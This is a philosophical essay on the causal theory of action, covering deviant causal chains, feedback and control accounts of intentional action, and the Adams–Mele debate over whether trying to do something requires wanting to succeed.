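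But the same trouble can arise one step later. Suppose the man does form an intention in action to open his fingers, and this unnerves him, so that his hand jerks open. That intention caused his fingers to open, as its self-reference requires, yet he had no more control than before. The self-reference specifies what must cause the movement, but not how it must do so.

Adams and Mele think Searle's account fails because it lacks a feedback condition. An intention in action, as he describes it, does not include information from the body about how the movement is going. Adams and Mele don't think it should, since on their model perception supplies this information. But nothing else in Searle's account supplies it, so on his account the agent might as well have no control over a movement once it has started.

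They also find him unclear about what the self-referring content is. In one formulation it concerns an arm's going up, which is a movement, and in another the person's raising the arm, which is an action. Mele had already argued against the self-reference thesis in a separate 1987 paper.

### Actions too fast to correct

Unlike carrying a cup, snapping one's fingers leaves no time for corrections. Critics of feedback models have long pointed to such "ballistic" movements, which nobody can alter once they are under way. Adams and Mele use this point against Searle, but it is also a problem for their own view. If controlling a movement requires feedback, it seems that nobody can snap his fingers intentionally.

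A dart is out of the thrower's control once it leaves his hand, but Adams can easily answer this part of the objection, because he requires the loop to hold only until the thrower's own movements are over. That answer doesn't cover movements that are themselves too quick to correct. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley contrasts a leopard, which can guide its attack from start to finish, with a frog catching a fly with its tongue. Kelley calls the frog's kind of action "point-and-shoot" and thinks people perform such actions too.

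Slow movements can also lack feedback. In *Planning and representing intentional action*, Hommel (2003) reports that people who have lost the feeling of movement in their legs can still move them in a goal-directed way with their eyes closed. On a strict reading of Adams's second condition, they would not be moving their legs intentionally, which is hard to believe.

Adams and Mele could appeal to open-loop feedback, which uses a copy of the command and so is available even when there is no time for feedback from the limb. The copy might allow a person to cancel a wrong command, but it could not reveal that the muscles had failed to carry out a correct one. It therefore provides much less control than the feedback loop that keeps the tea in the cup.

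John Bishop, another defender of the causal theory, requires feedback to return to the agent only if the action involves feedback, and some actions may involve none. He requires sensitivity in every case, which means that if the agent had intended something different, the movement would have differed to match. Someone who snaps the fingers of his right hand would have snapped those of his left if he had intended that instead. This seems a better condition for very fast actions, and it keeps the idea behind the feedback model, that the movement must depend on what the agent intends.

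Decisions are a special case because they are momentary and their outcome is open until the agent makes them. Before Harry Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb, he intended to decide what to do, but he did not yet intend to decide on the bomb. Shepherd (2014) points out in *Deciding as Intentional Action* that such an intention gives the agent nothing specific to match. It couldn't have guided Truman to one decision over the other, even with unlimited time. Shepherd looks for control over decisions in the skill with which people deliberate and direct their attention.

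### Chains that run through another agent

An example of Christopher Peacocke's seems to show that sensitivity is not sufficient either. A neurophysiologist reads an intention from a patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to his muscles, so that his body moves exactly as he intends. If he had intended another movement, she would have produced that one. Peacocke denies that the patient acts, because people must originate their own actions. He concludes that the causal chain "should not run through the intentions of another person".

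Bishop replies with a case in which an assistant intentionally holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. This chain also runs through another person's intentions, but the patient seems to move his own arm. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* agrees that Peacocke's ban is arbitrary, and then examines Bishop's attempt to improve on it.

Bishop proposes asking where the feedback goes. In the assistant's case, it returns to the patient's brain. In the other case, the neurophysiologist watches the movement and corrects it herself, so the patient has at best indirect control of his body.

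*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises two objections to Bishop's condition. The neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, just as she passes his intention on to his muscles. Or someone could use mirrors and fake images to show the patient a movement that matches his own only by accident. In both cases information reaches the patient's brain, so the condition holds, but the movement still appears deviant.

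Adams's version can deal with the mirrors better because it requires that the patient's own movements provide the information. Adams and Mele also use "information" in Dretske's technical sense, in which information can't be false, so an image of someone else's arm carries no information about the patient's. Their account then depends on Dretske's theory being right, and the objector warns that theories of this kind have well-known problems.

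The other objection is much weaker once we ask who makes the corrections. If the patient compares the feedback with what he intends, and the neurophysiologist only relays the results, she is doing what the assistant does, though with more equipment, and the patient may be moving his own arm. If she makes the corrections herself, he does not control the movement, however much information she sends him.

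Kelley adds that it matters whether the agent makes use of the other person. If you intend to kick your leg and a doctor who has read your mind taps your knee with a hammer, you do not control the kick. But if you knew the doctor would do this and relied on it, you and the doctor would both control the kick, in different ways and to different degrees. Adams and Mele make a similar distinction in their 1992 paper about a man who doesn't know that someone is reading his mind. They remark that the case would be different if he had formed his intention partly to give the mind-reader a certain thought.

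### Shepherd on control

Joshua Shepherd, whose dissertation Mele supervised, developed the idea that deviance is a loss of control, but he defines control without mentioning feedback. *The contours of control* (Shepherd 2013) starts with Frankie, a hopeless baseball player. A film has persuaded him that he only has to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. His intention caused the swing and the result was what he intended, but we would not expect him to do it again.

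According to Shepherd, Frankie lacks the ability to carry out his intention repeatedly, even when the circumstances vary a little. The pitch might be slightly faster or higher, or his muscles might be more tired. Shepherd measures control by how often a person would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of such circumstances, with the intention held fixed. For example, if Bill would hit the bullseye in 11 of 100 circumstances, his control over hitting it is 0.11. If he would come within an inch of it in 46 of them, his control over getting that close is 0.46.

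Shepherd then uses this measure to define non-deviant causation. An intention causes behaviour non-deviantly if the behaviour matches the intention about as well as the person's behaviour normally does in such circumstances, and comes about by a causal route that leads to that result often enough. The bullet that glanced off the lamp post fails this test, because shooting wide and relying on lamp posts seldom works. The perfectly aimed bullet that two lamp posts deflect also fails, although it meets Adams's three conditions.

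Feedback matters because it is one way to make success repeatable. A man carrying a full cup of tea across a room would spill some on most trips if he could not correct the cup's tilt. But a practised dart player may have a great deal of control even when he releases the dart too quickly to make any correction.

Shepherd leaves the mechanism open, so he also avoids a difficulty for more specific proposals. Wayne Wu explains control by the way an intention directs attention, and Shepherd objects that this process could itself go wrong and produce the right result by accident. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* argues similarly that deviance can affect motor representations, even though some philosophers had hoped that appealing to them would solve the problem.

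Shepherd's account does less well where success is easy. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. Any movement will make it fall, so it falls whenever it intends to. Shepherd accepts that its intention causes the fall non-deviantly. But the man with the vase may be in much the same position. If he shakes whenever he intends to drop something valuable, and shaking always makes him drop it, his success is as repeatable as the angel's. Shepherd could reply that the man planned to drop the vase in a particular way, but he may have had no such plan.

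Kelley allows that a man like this has a little control. In a similar case of Davidson's, a climber's intention to drop his partner makes his hands shake until he drops him, and Kelley points out that the climber would not have done so if he had intended not to. That point concerns what the climber might have intended beforehand, whereas Adams's remark about the vase concerns a change of mind after the intention has taken effect, when the man can no longer prevent the fall. For a slow action such as carrying a cup, control has to last throughout the movement, and repeatable success does not guarantee that it will.

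## The component view: the intention is part of the trying

Adams and Mele agree that the man carrying the tea needs his intention until the cup is on the table. Adams also holds that the intention is part of the man's trying to carry the cup.

### What Adams claims

In a footnote to his 1994 paper, Adams writes that tryings "consist of components and of one component's causing another". A trying to A therefore has three ingredients:

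- an intention to A, or a desire to A together with the relevant beliefs
- bodily or mental events
- a causal connection, through which the intention or desire brings about those events in the right way

Suppose Landry's patient intends to raise his hand, and at that moment the doctor lifts it for him. Both the intention and the movement occur, but the movement is not part of the patient's trying, because his intention did not cause it. Requiring this causal connection also lets Adams avoid Ruben's objection to treating a trying as a sum, because a process with different causal connections is a different process.

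An attempt need not involve movement. When someone tries to remember a phone number, his intention sets off a search of his memory. Adams points out that this person gets feedback too, since he knows by introspection whether he has recalled the number. Adams adds that a rapid sequence of movements does not require an equally rapid sequence of intentions, so one intention can cover all the keystrokes in a familiar word.

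Another of Adams's footnotes is harder to reconcile with the component view, because it describes an intention as causing "bodily (or mental) events in which the attempt to do A consists". Taken alone, this would mean that the intention causes the whole attempt and is not part of it, which is the causal view. But Adams goes on to discuss whether a certain "causing" constitutes an attempt, so he cannot mean that an attempt consists only of the intention's effects.

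### Which effects belong to the attempt

If Dave's intention to quit smoking makes him aware that he intends to quit, his intention has caused a mental event, but he has not yet tried to quit. Adams uses such awareness as an example to show that only some of an intention's effects can be part of an attempt.

The example rules out awareness but gives no test for other effects. Adams's feedback model suggests that only effects the intention guides towards the goal count. This gives the right result for the man with the vase, who was not trying to drop it by shaking. But the test is too strict if it requires a working feedback loop, because Landry's patient had none and still tried. Yaffe's condition, that the intention must cause some event on the path to the action, covers the patient.

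It is not always clear what lies on that path. George Wilson raises a problem for theorists who require an intention to cause an action directly. He describes a weightlifter whose intention to lift a great weight causes a rush of nervous excitement, without which he could not budge it. Mele replies, in an encyclopedia entry on action, that the intention can start the lift directly and also produce the excitement that the lift needs. The excitement might then be only a condition of success, like chalk on the hands. But a component theorist could accept this causal story and still count the excitement as a stage of the attempt, so the causal facts alone do not settle where a trying begins and ends.

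### Actions as parts of larger actions

Philosophers also use the word "componential" for a view about how to count actions in cases like Davidson's man at the light switch. Maher's *Action individuation* (2011) distinguishes three accounts of such cases. Davidson counts one action with several descriptions. Alvin Goldman counts a different action for each property the man exemplifies, so flipping the switch and turning on the light are two actions. The intermediate account also counts several actions, but the larger ones usually contain things that Davidson would treat only as effects. For instance, turning on the light includes the light's going on.

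One argument for the intermediate account starts with the man lighting the room by moving his hand. If moving his hand was the same action as alerting the burglar, then his alerting the burglar lit the room, which seems false. The problem disappears if alerting the burglar includes the burglar becoming alarmed and moving the hand does not.

This argument is about whether an action includes its effects on the switch, the bulb and the burglar, whereas Adams's claim is about what happens before the body moves. A philosopher could count the light's going on as part of the man's action and still treat the man's intention as a separate cause. Adams does not need any particular way of counting actions. He says he could make his points either with Davidson's talk of descriptions or by referring to the properties of an act.

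The parts also differ in kind. On the intermediate account, a large action can have smaller actions as parts, such as the man's flipping the switch. His intention to flip the switch is a state, not an action. In his encyclopedia entry, Mele uses "componential" for the view about counting actions, but in his 1994 reply he uses it for Adams's kind of view.

### Dretske's account of behaviour

Mele links the component view to Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) explains Dretske's idea with a rat that presses a lever for food when a light comes on. If an experimenter takes hold of the rat's paw and moves it, the movement is not part of the rat's behaviour, because its cause is outside the rat. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The movement is the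 product of this process, not the behaviour itself.

Dretske treats human action in the same way. As McCann (1993) summarises the view in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, when Jimmy wiggles his ears, the motion of his ears is only a component of his action. The action is the whole sequence in which something inside Jimmy causes the motion. Snoring and blinking also have internal causes, so Dretske counts them as behaviour, but he calls behaviour an action only when the internal cause consists of the agent's reasons.

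Ordinary questions about behaviour give this account some support. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) says that someone who asks "Why did the cup rise?" wants an explanation of an event, while someone who asks "Why did you lift the cup?" seems to want an explanation of a causal process that ends with the cup's rising.

Adams cannot apply this account to trying without changing it, because Dretske's process ends in a movement and some tryings do not. Adams and Mele note that Searle took cases like Landry's patient as evidence that an action's mental and bodily components can occur separately. For Searle, the patient has only the mental component left, but Adams needs more than that, because an intention alone is not a trying. The signals that the patient's intention sends towards his arm can supply the rest, because they are bodily events even if they do not move the arm.

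### How a thought's content could explain behaviour

Dretske wanted to solve a problem about explanation. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. His legs move because of his muscles, which contract because of impulses from his nervous system. A biologist could presumably explain every step of his walk this way, without mentioning his desire or his belief.

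Davidson's thesis that reasons are causes does not remove the problem. Even if the man's belief is a brain state that makes his legs move, what the belief is about may have nothing to do with its power to move them. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's 1990 comparison to a brick that breaks a window. The brick was made in Hoboken, but that is irrelevant to why the window broke.

Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) illustrates it with a computer mouse. When someone moves the mouse and the cursor moves, the movement of the mouse is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they make moving the mouse move the cursor rather than, for example, turn off the screen. Dretske argues that facts about what a mental state represents can be structuring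 causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it.

In the rat's case, this works as follows.

1. Before training, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. Dretske says that this state indicates the light. It does not yet make the rat press the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing it when the light is off brings nothing.
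3. As this happens repeatedly, the brain state comes to cause the pressing. It acquires this power because it indicates the light, which is when pressing pays.
4. The state now has the function of indicating the light, and therefore represents that the light is on. Dretske regards it as a belief, or at least a primitive form of one. It can also be false, since a state can have a function that it fails to perform.

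In the third step, Dretske identifies a basic desire for food with the rat's tendency to form such connections when the result is food.

A neurobiologist can therefore explain how the light leads to the paw's movement, while the rat's history with the light explains why that brain state causes that movement and not another. If behaviour is C's causing M, the rat's history explains its behaviour, and this explanation does not compete with the neurobiologist's.

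Adams took up this problem in "Causal Contents", published in *Dretske and His Critics* (1991). He later cited the paper as a source for the component view, and he and Mele cited it for readers who worried that neurobiology and the philosophy of action do not mix. Adams's *Fodor's modal argument* (1993) clearly states his commitment in its opening: "What we do, intentionally, depends upon the intentional contents of our thoughts."

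His opponent in the 1993 paper, Jerry Fodor, argued that if two people have physically identical brains, their thoughts cannot differ in causal power, even if their different surroundings mean they are thinking about different things. The component view suggests the reply that, although the two people's bodies will move in the same way, they may be trying to do different things, because their attempts include thoughts with different contents. Fodor could object that this makes content matter only by definition. If the behaviour includes the thought, any difference between thoughts counts as a difference in behaviour, whether or not it has any effect.

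Dretske's theory of learning would answer that objection if it were correct, because it gives content a causal history, but Ludwig finds serious faults in it. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. So the belief did not acquire its content by causing any one movement. Ludwig also objects that the rat's brain state represents the light only once it has come to cause the pressing, so the fact that it represents the light cannot explain how it came to cause the pressing. The explanation is that the state indicated the light before it represented anything.

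Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports another common criticism, that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know what content contributes on each particular occasion. We want to know why Dave threw out this pack today, and he may never have thrown one out before. Lockery and Stich find that the theory fits what neurobiologists know about simple conditioning and think it could be useful in animal psychology, but they deny that it captures human thought.

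These objections do not refute the component view, since someone can hold that behaviour is C's causing M and reject Dretske's account of how C gets its content. But they remove one of the main reasons for adopting the view. Even if Dretske's account of content were right, a causal theorist could use it too. She could say that the behaviour is the movement, that C is its cause, and that we can still ask why C causes movements of that kind. Adams therefore needs arguments that apply to trying in particular.

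### The argument from motivation

Adams's 1994 paper contains three such arguments, one for each role he thinks a desire plays in an attempt. The simplest is about motivation. Dave will not try to quit smoking unless something motivates him to, and motivation comes in the form of desire. Adams concludes that when someone tries to A, his motivation is his desire to A.

Whether motivation always involves desire depends partly on what "desire" means. Mele observes that philosophers often use the word for motivation of any kind. In that sense the premise is hard to deny, but it shows only that Dave wants something, not that he wants to quit. Mele attacks the argument here, using cases in which a person has a reason to try to do something but does not care whether the attempt succeeds.

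Even if the argument works, it shows only that the desire must be present and must move Dave to act. The desire could meet both conditions as a cause outside the attempt. Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go to the barber, and we can explain why he went without treating the desire as part of the trip.

### What makes it an attempt to quit

The argument from Dave's two possible motives goes further, because it concerns what his attempt is as well as why he makes it. The premise is that throwing out the pack is part of an attempt to quit only because Dave does it out of a desire to quit, and the conclusion is that this desire helps constitute the attempt.

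In *Trying the Impossible*, a reply to Adams, Ludwig (1995) examines the premise and asks what makes an activity a trying to do one particular thing. He attributes to Adams the answer that the person must intend to A, the intention must cause the activity in the right way, and the person must not believe that the activity has no chance of bringing A about.

Ludwig doubts that these conditions are sufficient. Suppose a man intends to hit a softball more than 50 metres, but only holds his bat out over the plate. He thinks there is a very small chance that the ball will bounce off it and travel that far. Ludwig denies that the man is trying to hit it that far. He thinks an activity is a trying to A only if the agent thinks of it as designed to bring A about, and this man does not think of holding out the bat that way.

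Adams could answer that the man's intention is not causing his activity in the right way. Someone who is settled on hitting a ball 50 metres and knows how to swing a bat will swing it. If he just holds it out, something else is probably controlling what he does. Adams could also accept Ludwig's condition, because an intention normally includes a plan that specifies what the agent takes to be a means to his goal.

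The larger difficulty is that "constitute" in the conclusion can mean two things. The desire may make the attempt count as an attempt to quit, or it may be part of the attempt. Davidson's sunburn example already suggests that the premise supports only the first reading, and an example in Mele's encyclopedia entry shows the difference. A piece of paper is a genuine dollar bill partly because the US Treasury produced it in the right way. A perfect duplicate that a thief prints with stolen plates and stolen paper is counterfeit. The Treasury's role helps make the first bill genuine, but the Treasury is not part of the bill.

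Dave's two acts could be like the two bills. The acts differ in what they contain on the component view, and in what caused them on the causal view. Both views explain why only one of the acts is part of an attempt to quit, so the example gives no reason to prefer the component view.

### The argument from guidance

An attempt does not outlast its motive, whereas a dollar bill remains genuine after the Treasury has destroyed the plates that printed it. Suppose Dave throws out his cigarettes on Monday to quit, loses interest in quitting on Wednesday, and does not smoke on Thursday because he is in bed with flu. His not smoking on Thursday is not part of an attempt to quit.

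This fits the feedback model, on which the guidance lasts only as long as the intention. Success normally ends an attempt too. Alice would stop pushing if the door opened, because she would have what she wanted. Adams regards it as a mark of desire that a person who knows his desire has been satisfied will normally stop pursuing its object, at least for a while. If the desire must be present for the whole attempt, and controls it throughout, it is natural to regard the desire as part of the attempt.

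However, something can sustain a process throughout without being part of it. A pan of water boils only as long as the flame under it burns, but the flame is not part of the boiling. Mele can say the same about intention. When he discusses the weightlifter, he insists that the intention to lift the weight is active as long as the lifting continues, and he treats it as a cause.

Adams can reply that an intention does more than a flame, since it sets the standard for correcting the action. A thermostat is a better comparison. Its target temperature is part of the process of regulating the room's temperature, because a heater without a target would not be regulating anything. But the target is not part of the warming of the room. Similarly, the intention is part of trying to carry the tea if trying is the process of keeping one's movements directed at that goal, but it is the cause of the trying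 if trying is only the resulting walking and levelling of the hand.

Of the three arguments, this one best supports the component view, because it treats the intention as part of the process and not just part of its history. But it does not apply to every trying. Someone who snaps his fingers tries to do so, and Landry's patient tried to raise his hand, although neither could use feedback to regulate anything.

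## Trying to do what one has no desire to achieve

Adams's three arguments for the component view all assume that a person who tries to do something wants to do it. Mele thinks this is false, arguing that an indifferent agent, someone who has a reason to try but no desire to succeed, can still try. If he is right, some attempts neither include a desire to succeed nor are caused by one.

### The shatterproof widget

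Philosophers already had examples of this sort when the dispute began. In one, a woman tries to shatter her prized widget to prove to a friend that it is shatterproof. She has no wish to shatter it. Mele mentioned the case in "He Wants to Try" (1990) but set it aside as unpersuasive.

One weakness of the case is that the woman is sure the widget will not break. A sceptic can say that she is trying to hit it as hard as she can, which she does want to do, and that she is not trying to shatter it.

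Holguín and Lederman defend similar examples against this kind of doubt. Someone pushes on a wall for exercise, certain that it will stay up. He may badly want it to, because its fall would destroy a priceless work of art. In another version, he pushes on it to convince the shareholders of a wall-building company that their product cannot fall over. They argue that the demonstration would be a fraud if he were only pretending to try to push the wall over. And if the wall did fall, it would be strange for him to explain that he had merely been acting as if he were trying.

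The remark about what he could say afterwards is somewhat persuasive. The point about fraud is less so, because a man who pushes with all his strength puts the same load on the wall whether or not he is trying to topple it, and the load is what the shareholders need to see. An example in which the agent thinks he might succeed would be better.

### Belton and the mind-reader

Mele offered such an example, which Adams (1997) retells in detail in *Cognitive Trying*. Brett offers Belton fifty dollars to try to solve a mate-in-two chess problem within five minutes. Belton has to find a first move that forces checkmate on the second move, whatever the opponent replies. He is very bad at such problems and knows it, but Brett assures him that he only has to try. Belton is convinced that Brett can read minds and will know whether he has tried.

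Each detail rules out an easy answer. Belton might find the solution, so nobody can say he thinks success is impossible. Solving the problem would earn him nothing extra, so the money gives him no reason to want to solve it. He also believes he would lose the fifty dollars if he only pretended to try.

Belton might still want to solve the problem out of pride or curiosity, so Mele stipulates in his 1991 rejoinder, which Adams quotes, that Belton is "absolutely indifferent to his actually solving the puzzle". This indifference is not due to Belton's low expectations. As Mele notes, someone can want to do a thing while believing that he probably won't do it. Most people who buy a lottery ticket, for example, want to win.

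### Thesis T

Belton wants to try to solve a problem because trying will earn him fifty dollars, but he does not want to solve it. If this description is coherent, a person can want to try to do something without wanting to do it. This claim is called thesis T in the exchange between Adams and Mele.

The two desires have different objects. A failed attempt would satisfy Belton's desire to try but not a desire to solve the problem. Adams grants Mele this much.

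But thesis T concerns only what Belton wants. Mele also holds that Belton can make the attempt while remaining indifferent to the result. That does not follow from thesis T, since people often want to do things they cannot do. One could therefore accept that Belton wants to try but deny that he can try unless he also comes to want a solution. Adams eventually adopted this position.

### How the dispute narrowed

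Adams replied to Mele in 1991 with "He Doesn't Really Want to Try", a title that states his view of Belton. He later listed it among the papers in which he had developed his account of goal-directed behaviour and feedback. In his rejoinder, Mele insisted that Belton was completely indifferent.

In his long 1994 paper, Adams still rejects thesis T, with one qualification about time. He allows that someone may now want to try to do something tomorrow without now wanting to do it. On Monday, for instance, Dave might want to try to quit on Friday, when his sister is coming to stay, although he has no desire to quit. But Adams denies that anyone can want to try now without now wanting to succeed. The qualification does not cover Belton, because he has five minutes.

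Mele answered that Belton has no motivation to solve the problem and, for this reason among others, does not intend to solve it.

In his last answer, "Of Epicycles and Elegance" (1994), Adams drops his objection to thesis T. He says that he may be able to want to try to quit smoking without wanting to quit. Other people keep nagging him, so he would like to acquire the desire to quit, and that is why he wants to try. He now objects only to the claim that he could actually try to quit while still lacking the desire to.

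The concession does not weaken the component view. On that view, a desire to quit is part of an attempt to quit, so wanting to try includes wanting to be moved by such a desire. We would therefore expect someone who lacks the desire but wishes he had it to want to try without wanting to quit. If he has to acquire the desire before he can begin, then he now wants to try later, which Adams's long paper already allowed.

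After this concession, both men accept that Belton may want to try to solve the problem without wanting to solve it. They still disagree about what has to go on in him during the five minutes for him to be trying.

### Going through the motions

In his last answer, Adams says that a person who sets about quitting without wanting to quit is merely going through the motions, in bad faith. He says the same about Belton in *Cognitive Trying*. On the component view, movements are part of an attempt only if the right mental state causes them, so if Belton wants only to produce the movements, he is just pushing pieces around. Adams suggests that Belton would be doing this in the hope that Brett would not notice and would pay him anyway.

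That last suggestion does not fit the example, because Belton thinks that Brett can read his mind. But this belief does not refute Adams, because it gives Belton a motive to try in earnest, and having a motive to do something does not guarantee that one can do it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Ludwig mentions in discussing offers of this kind, shows that paying someone to be in a certain state of mind does not always produce it. A billionaire offers you a fortune if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would have the money before the time came to drink, and you would not have to drink to get it. Many philosophers think that you could not form the intention, because you know that you will have no reason to drink once the money is yours.

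Belton's position is easier because he has nothing against solving the problem and can start work on it at once. To try, he has to pick a first move, look for a reply that escapes checkmate, and reject the move if he finds one. If he were only pretending to try, he might frown at the board, move a queen and wait for the time to run out. A man who doesn't care about the answer seems able to try in this way for fifty dollars.

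In his 1995 reply to Adams, Ludwig proposes that, other things being equal, a person who is trying to do something takes what he believes to be the most effective means available. Ludwig uses this condition to distinguish real attempts from shams. Suppose a lecturer has to be on campus in thirty minutes. He can easily get there by driving, and he might also make it by running if he doesn't collapse on the way. If he sets out on foot, he is not trying to get there on time, and may well be trying to avoid it while appearing to try.

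This condition needs exceptions. Holguín and Lederman point out that an excellent tennis player can try to beat a weak opponent while playing with his non-dominant hand. But Belton has no reason to handicap himself, and he meets the condition if he uses the best method he knows, whether or not he cares about the result.

Adams has a subtler way to redescribe such cases. He says that someone who strains at a weight he believes he cannot lift is trying to pull as hard as he can, not trying to lift it. One might similarly say that Belton is trying only to examine some chess moves. But although a person can pull harder without thinking about whether the weight will rise, nobody can examine moves in a mate-in-two problem without asking whether each one forces mate. Belton therefore has to measure what he does against a solution, even if he does not care whether he finds it.

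### Would Belton stop?

Adams has another reason for thinking that Belton wants to solve the problem. In a footnote to the long paper, Adams says that Belton would stop moving the pieces if he knew he had reached a solution, and Adams takes such stopping as a sign of desire.

But Belton would presumably also stop, with the problem still unsolved, if Brett handed him the fifty dollars after three minutes and told him that he had done enough. By the same test, he wanted the money. Someone who wanted the solution might have stayed at the board.

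There is also a simpler explanation of why Belton would stop on finding the solution. Nobody can go on trying to solve a problem that he knows he has solved, whether or not he wanted to solve it. If Brett instead paid Belton ten dollars for each minute he spent trying, with no limit, Belton would be sorry to find the answer early, because the payments would end. Yet once he had found it, he could only stop or pretend to keep trying.

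People who want something are also usually glad to get it and disappointed to miss it, and they take an easier route to it when one is available. Belton is neither glad to solve the problem nor disappointed to fail, and if Brett offered to show him the solution afterwards, he would not bother to look. By these tests, he has no desire to solve it, although he would stop once he had.

### The desire inside the attempt

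*Cognitive Trying* also contains an argument that does not depend on how Belton would behave. Adams builds it on his view that an attempt is a process in which a mental state causes movements and controls them. Part of it comes from his discussion of Belton, and part from a similar discussion of intention in the same paper. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A desire to try to solve the problem is a desire that such a process take place.
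2. The process has a mental state as one of its parts, so we can ask what that state is aimed at.
3. If it is aimed only at moving the pieces, the process is a case of going through the motions.
4. If it is aimed only at trying to solve the problem, we have to ask again what that trying consists of, and we are no nearer to an answer.
5. So it must be aimed at solving the problem.

Adams concludes that the state includes a desire to solve the problem. He thinks Mele's example seems convincing because the desire to try is much easier to satisfy than the desire to solve the problem, which is part of the attempt. Satisfying the desire to try requires only that some of the movements needed for a solution occur with the right cause, while solving the problem requires all of them.

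The five steps are persuasive for anyone who already accepts that tryings are processes of this kind. Something in Belton has to represent a solved problem, and his moves have to be checked against it. But Adams then takes a state aimed at a solution to be a desire for one, which is doubtful. On his account, a single desire both motivates an attempt and sets the standard for correcting it. That may be true of Dave, but Belton's motive is separate from his standard. He stays at the board because he wants fifty dollars, and he rejects a move because it does not force mate.

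Adams could reply that a standard does not cause action on its own. He says that he has many goals and that only some of them are causing him to act at any given time, so something like a desire has to activate a goal. That is true, but Belton's desire for money can activate the goal. His belief that he will be paid only if he searches for a solution links that desire to the goal, so he needs no further desire for the solution.

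Alternatively, Adams could say that any state which starts, sustains and guides behaviour towards a solution counts as a desire for it. On that definition, Belton wants to solve the problem for as long as he is working on it. But Mele denied that Belton has any motivation to solve the problem, not that he has a state of this sort, and calling the state a desire doesn't make Belton any less indifferent to solving it. Adams would keep his conclusion but lose his first argument, which relied on the desire to quit to explain why Dave bothers to try.

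Children raise a further difficulty for Adams, though it is a side issue. He thinks it would be very peculiar, and perhaps impossible, for a person to try to solve the problem without wanting to try. The first two steps of his argument imply that wanting to try is wanting one's own desire to cause one's movements. Mele has no objection to desires about desires, but he says he has never claimed that infants and animals want to try to do things, only that they want to do things and try to do them. Adams's own examples of trying include a toddler trying to walk, and it is hard to believe that she wants her desire to walk to move her legs, rather than simply wanting to walk. Adams could give up the claim that everyone who tries wants to try, since the rest of his account does not depend on it.

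### Wanting to succeed for the sake of trying

A defender of Adams might say that the money gives Belton a desire to solve the problem. He wants fifty dollars and can get it only by trying, so he comes to want a solution for the sake of trying.

Ludwig adapts an example from Mele's 1990 paper. Someone promises you a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not you succeed. The offer gives you a very good reason to try but no reason to succeed.

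To try, you would have to run each quarter of the mile in less than about 75 seconds, and speed up if the first quarter took 80. The five-minute mark would therefore guide your running in the way Adams and Mele describe, and you would be doing all this for the million euros.

People who want an end usually want the means to it, but that does not imply that you want to finish in under five minutes. Finishing in time is not a means to the money, which you will get even if you take longer. Nor is it a means to trying, because success comes at the end of an attempt, if at all, and so cannot help to bring the attempt about.

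The *desire* to succeed could still be a means to trying. If Adams is right that nobody can try without it, then the prize gives you a reason to acquire it, just as the nagging gives the smoker a reason to acquire a desire to quit. Ludwig reasons the same way about intention. He thinks that trying requires intending, so an offer of money for trying is also a reason to intend to succeed, though not a reason to run a fast mile. The parallel claim about desire would make the prize case consistent with Adams's view but would not support that view, because it assumes the disputed claim that trying requires the desire.

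It also gets the psychology wrong. People offered a prize for trying to run a mile in under five minutes can start by putting on their shoes. If the prize were for *wanting* to run a mile that fast, many of them would not know how to begin. They could tell themselves that it would be good to do, and wait to see whether they started to care.

Adams could answer that some desires come more easily than this. Someone playing cards may want very much to win, and stop caring as soon as the game ends. Perhaps the runner likewise takes on a desire to beat five minutes at the start of the race and drops it at the finish. This is the most plausible version of Adams's view, since many people who ran for the money would surely get caught up in the race. But some of them would get caught up in it only after a lap or two, though they were trying from the start. And taking on the desire for the length of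 the attempt should be much harder for someone who has good reason to dread success.

### The fragile friend

Holguín and Lederman describe such a person. You are playing chess with a friend who has a 99 per cent chance of winning. She is insecure and will be devastated if she loses. She will also be devastated, whoever wins, if she notices that you are not trying your hardest to beat her, and she is good at spotting pretence. You enjoy the game but do not care about winning for its own sake.

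If you hold back, your friend will probably notice and suffer for it. If you try your hardest, there is about a one in a hundred chance that you will win and upset her. Holguín and Lederman conclude that trying to beat her is the best thing to do, and that there is plausibly no sense in which you want to beat her.

This example improves on the earlier ones. You might win, so it avoids the problem with the widget and wall examples. It also needs no mind-reader or prize, and you hope to lose, whereas Belton does not care either way.

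Adams could point out that the friend sees only your moves, and so would not catch a player who made good moves without trying to win. But the reply about Belton's search also applies here. A move is good to the extent that it improves your chances of winning, or at least of not losing, so you cannot choose your best moves without judging how they affect those chances.

The idea that you want to win for as long as the game lasts also looks less attractive here. Suppose your friend blunders and you could checkmate her on the next move. If you have been trying your hardest to win, you play the move, but with regret. Adams could insist that part of you wants to win, since people often want a thing in one respect and dread it in another, as a patient can want a tooth out and dread losing it. But the patient has a reason to want the tooth out, such as the pain. You have a reason to try to win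 but no reason to win, so the only evidence that part of you wants to win is that you are trying.

Suppose instead that you would pretend to overlook the checkmate if you were sure of getting away with it. Then we may reasonably doubt that you were ever trying your hardest. This case fits Adams's view that a goal must control the attempt to achieve it, because you would stop playing to win whenever it was safe. But your friend is observant, so you may decide before the first move to play every position for a win, whatever you feel about it. The goal then controls your moves, even though you still hope they fail.

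### Reasons for trying and reasons for succeeding

Hornsby (1995) took up the question in *Reasons for trying*, soon after the Adams–Mele dispute. Holguín and Lederman credit her with the point they make with the fragile friend example, that one can try to do something without wanting to do it even when one thinks success is possible.

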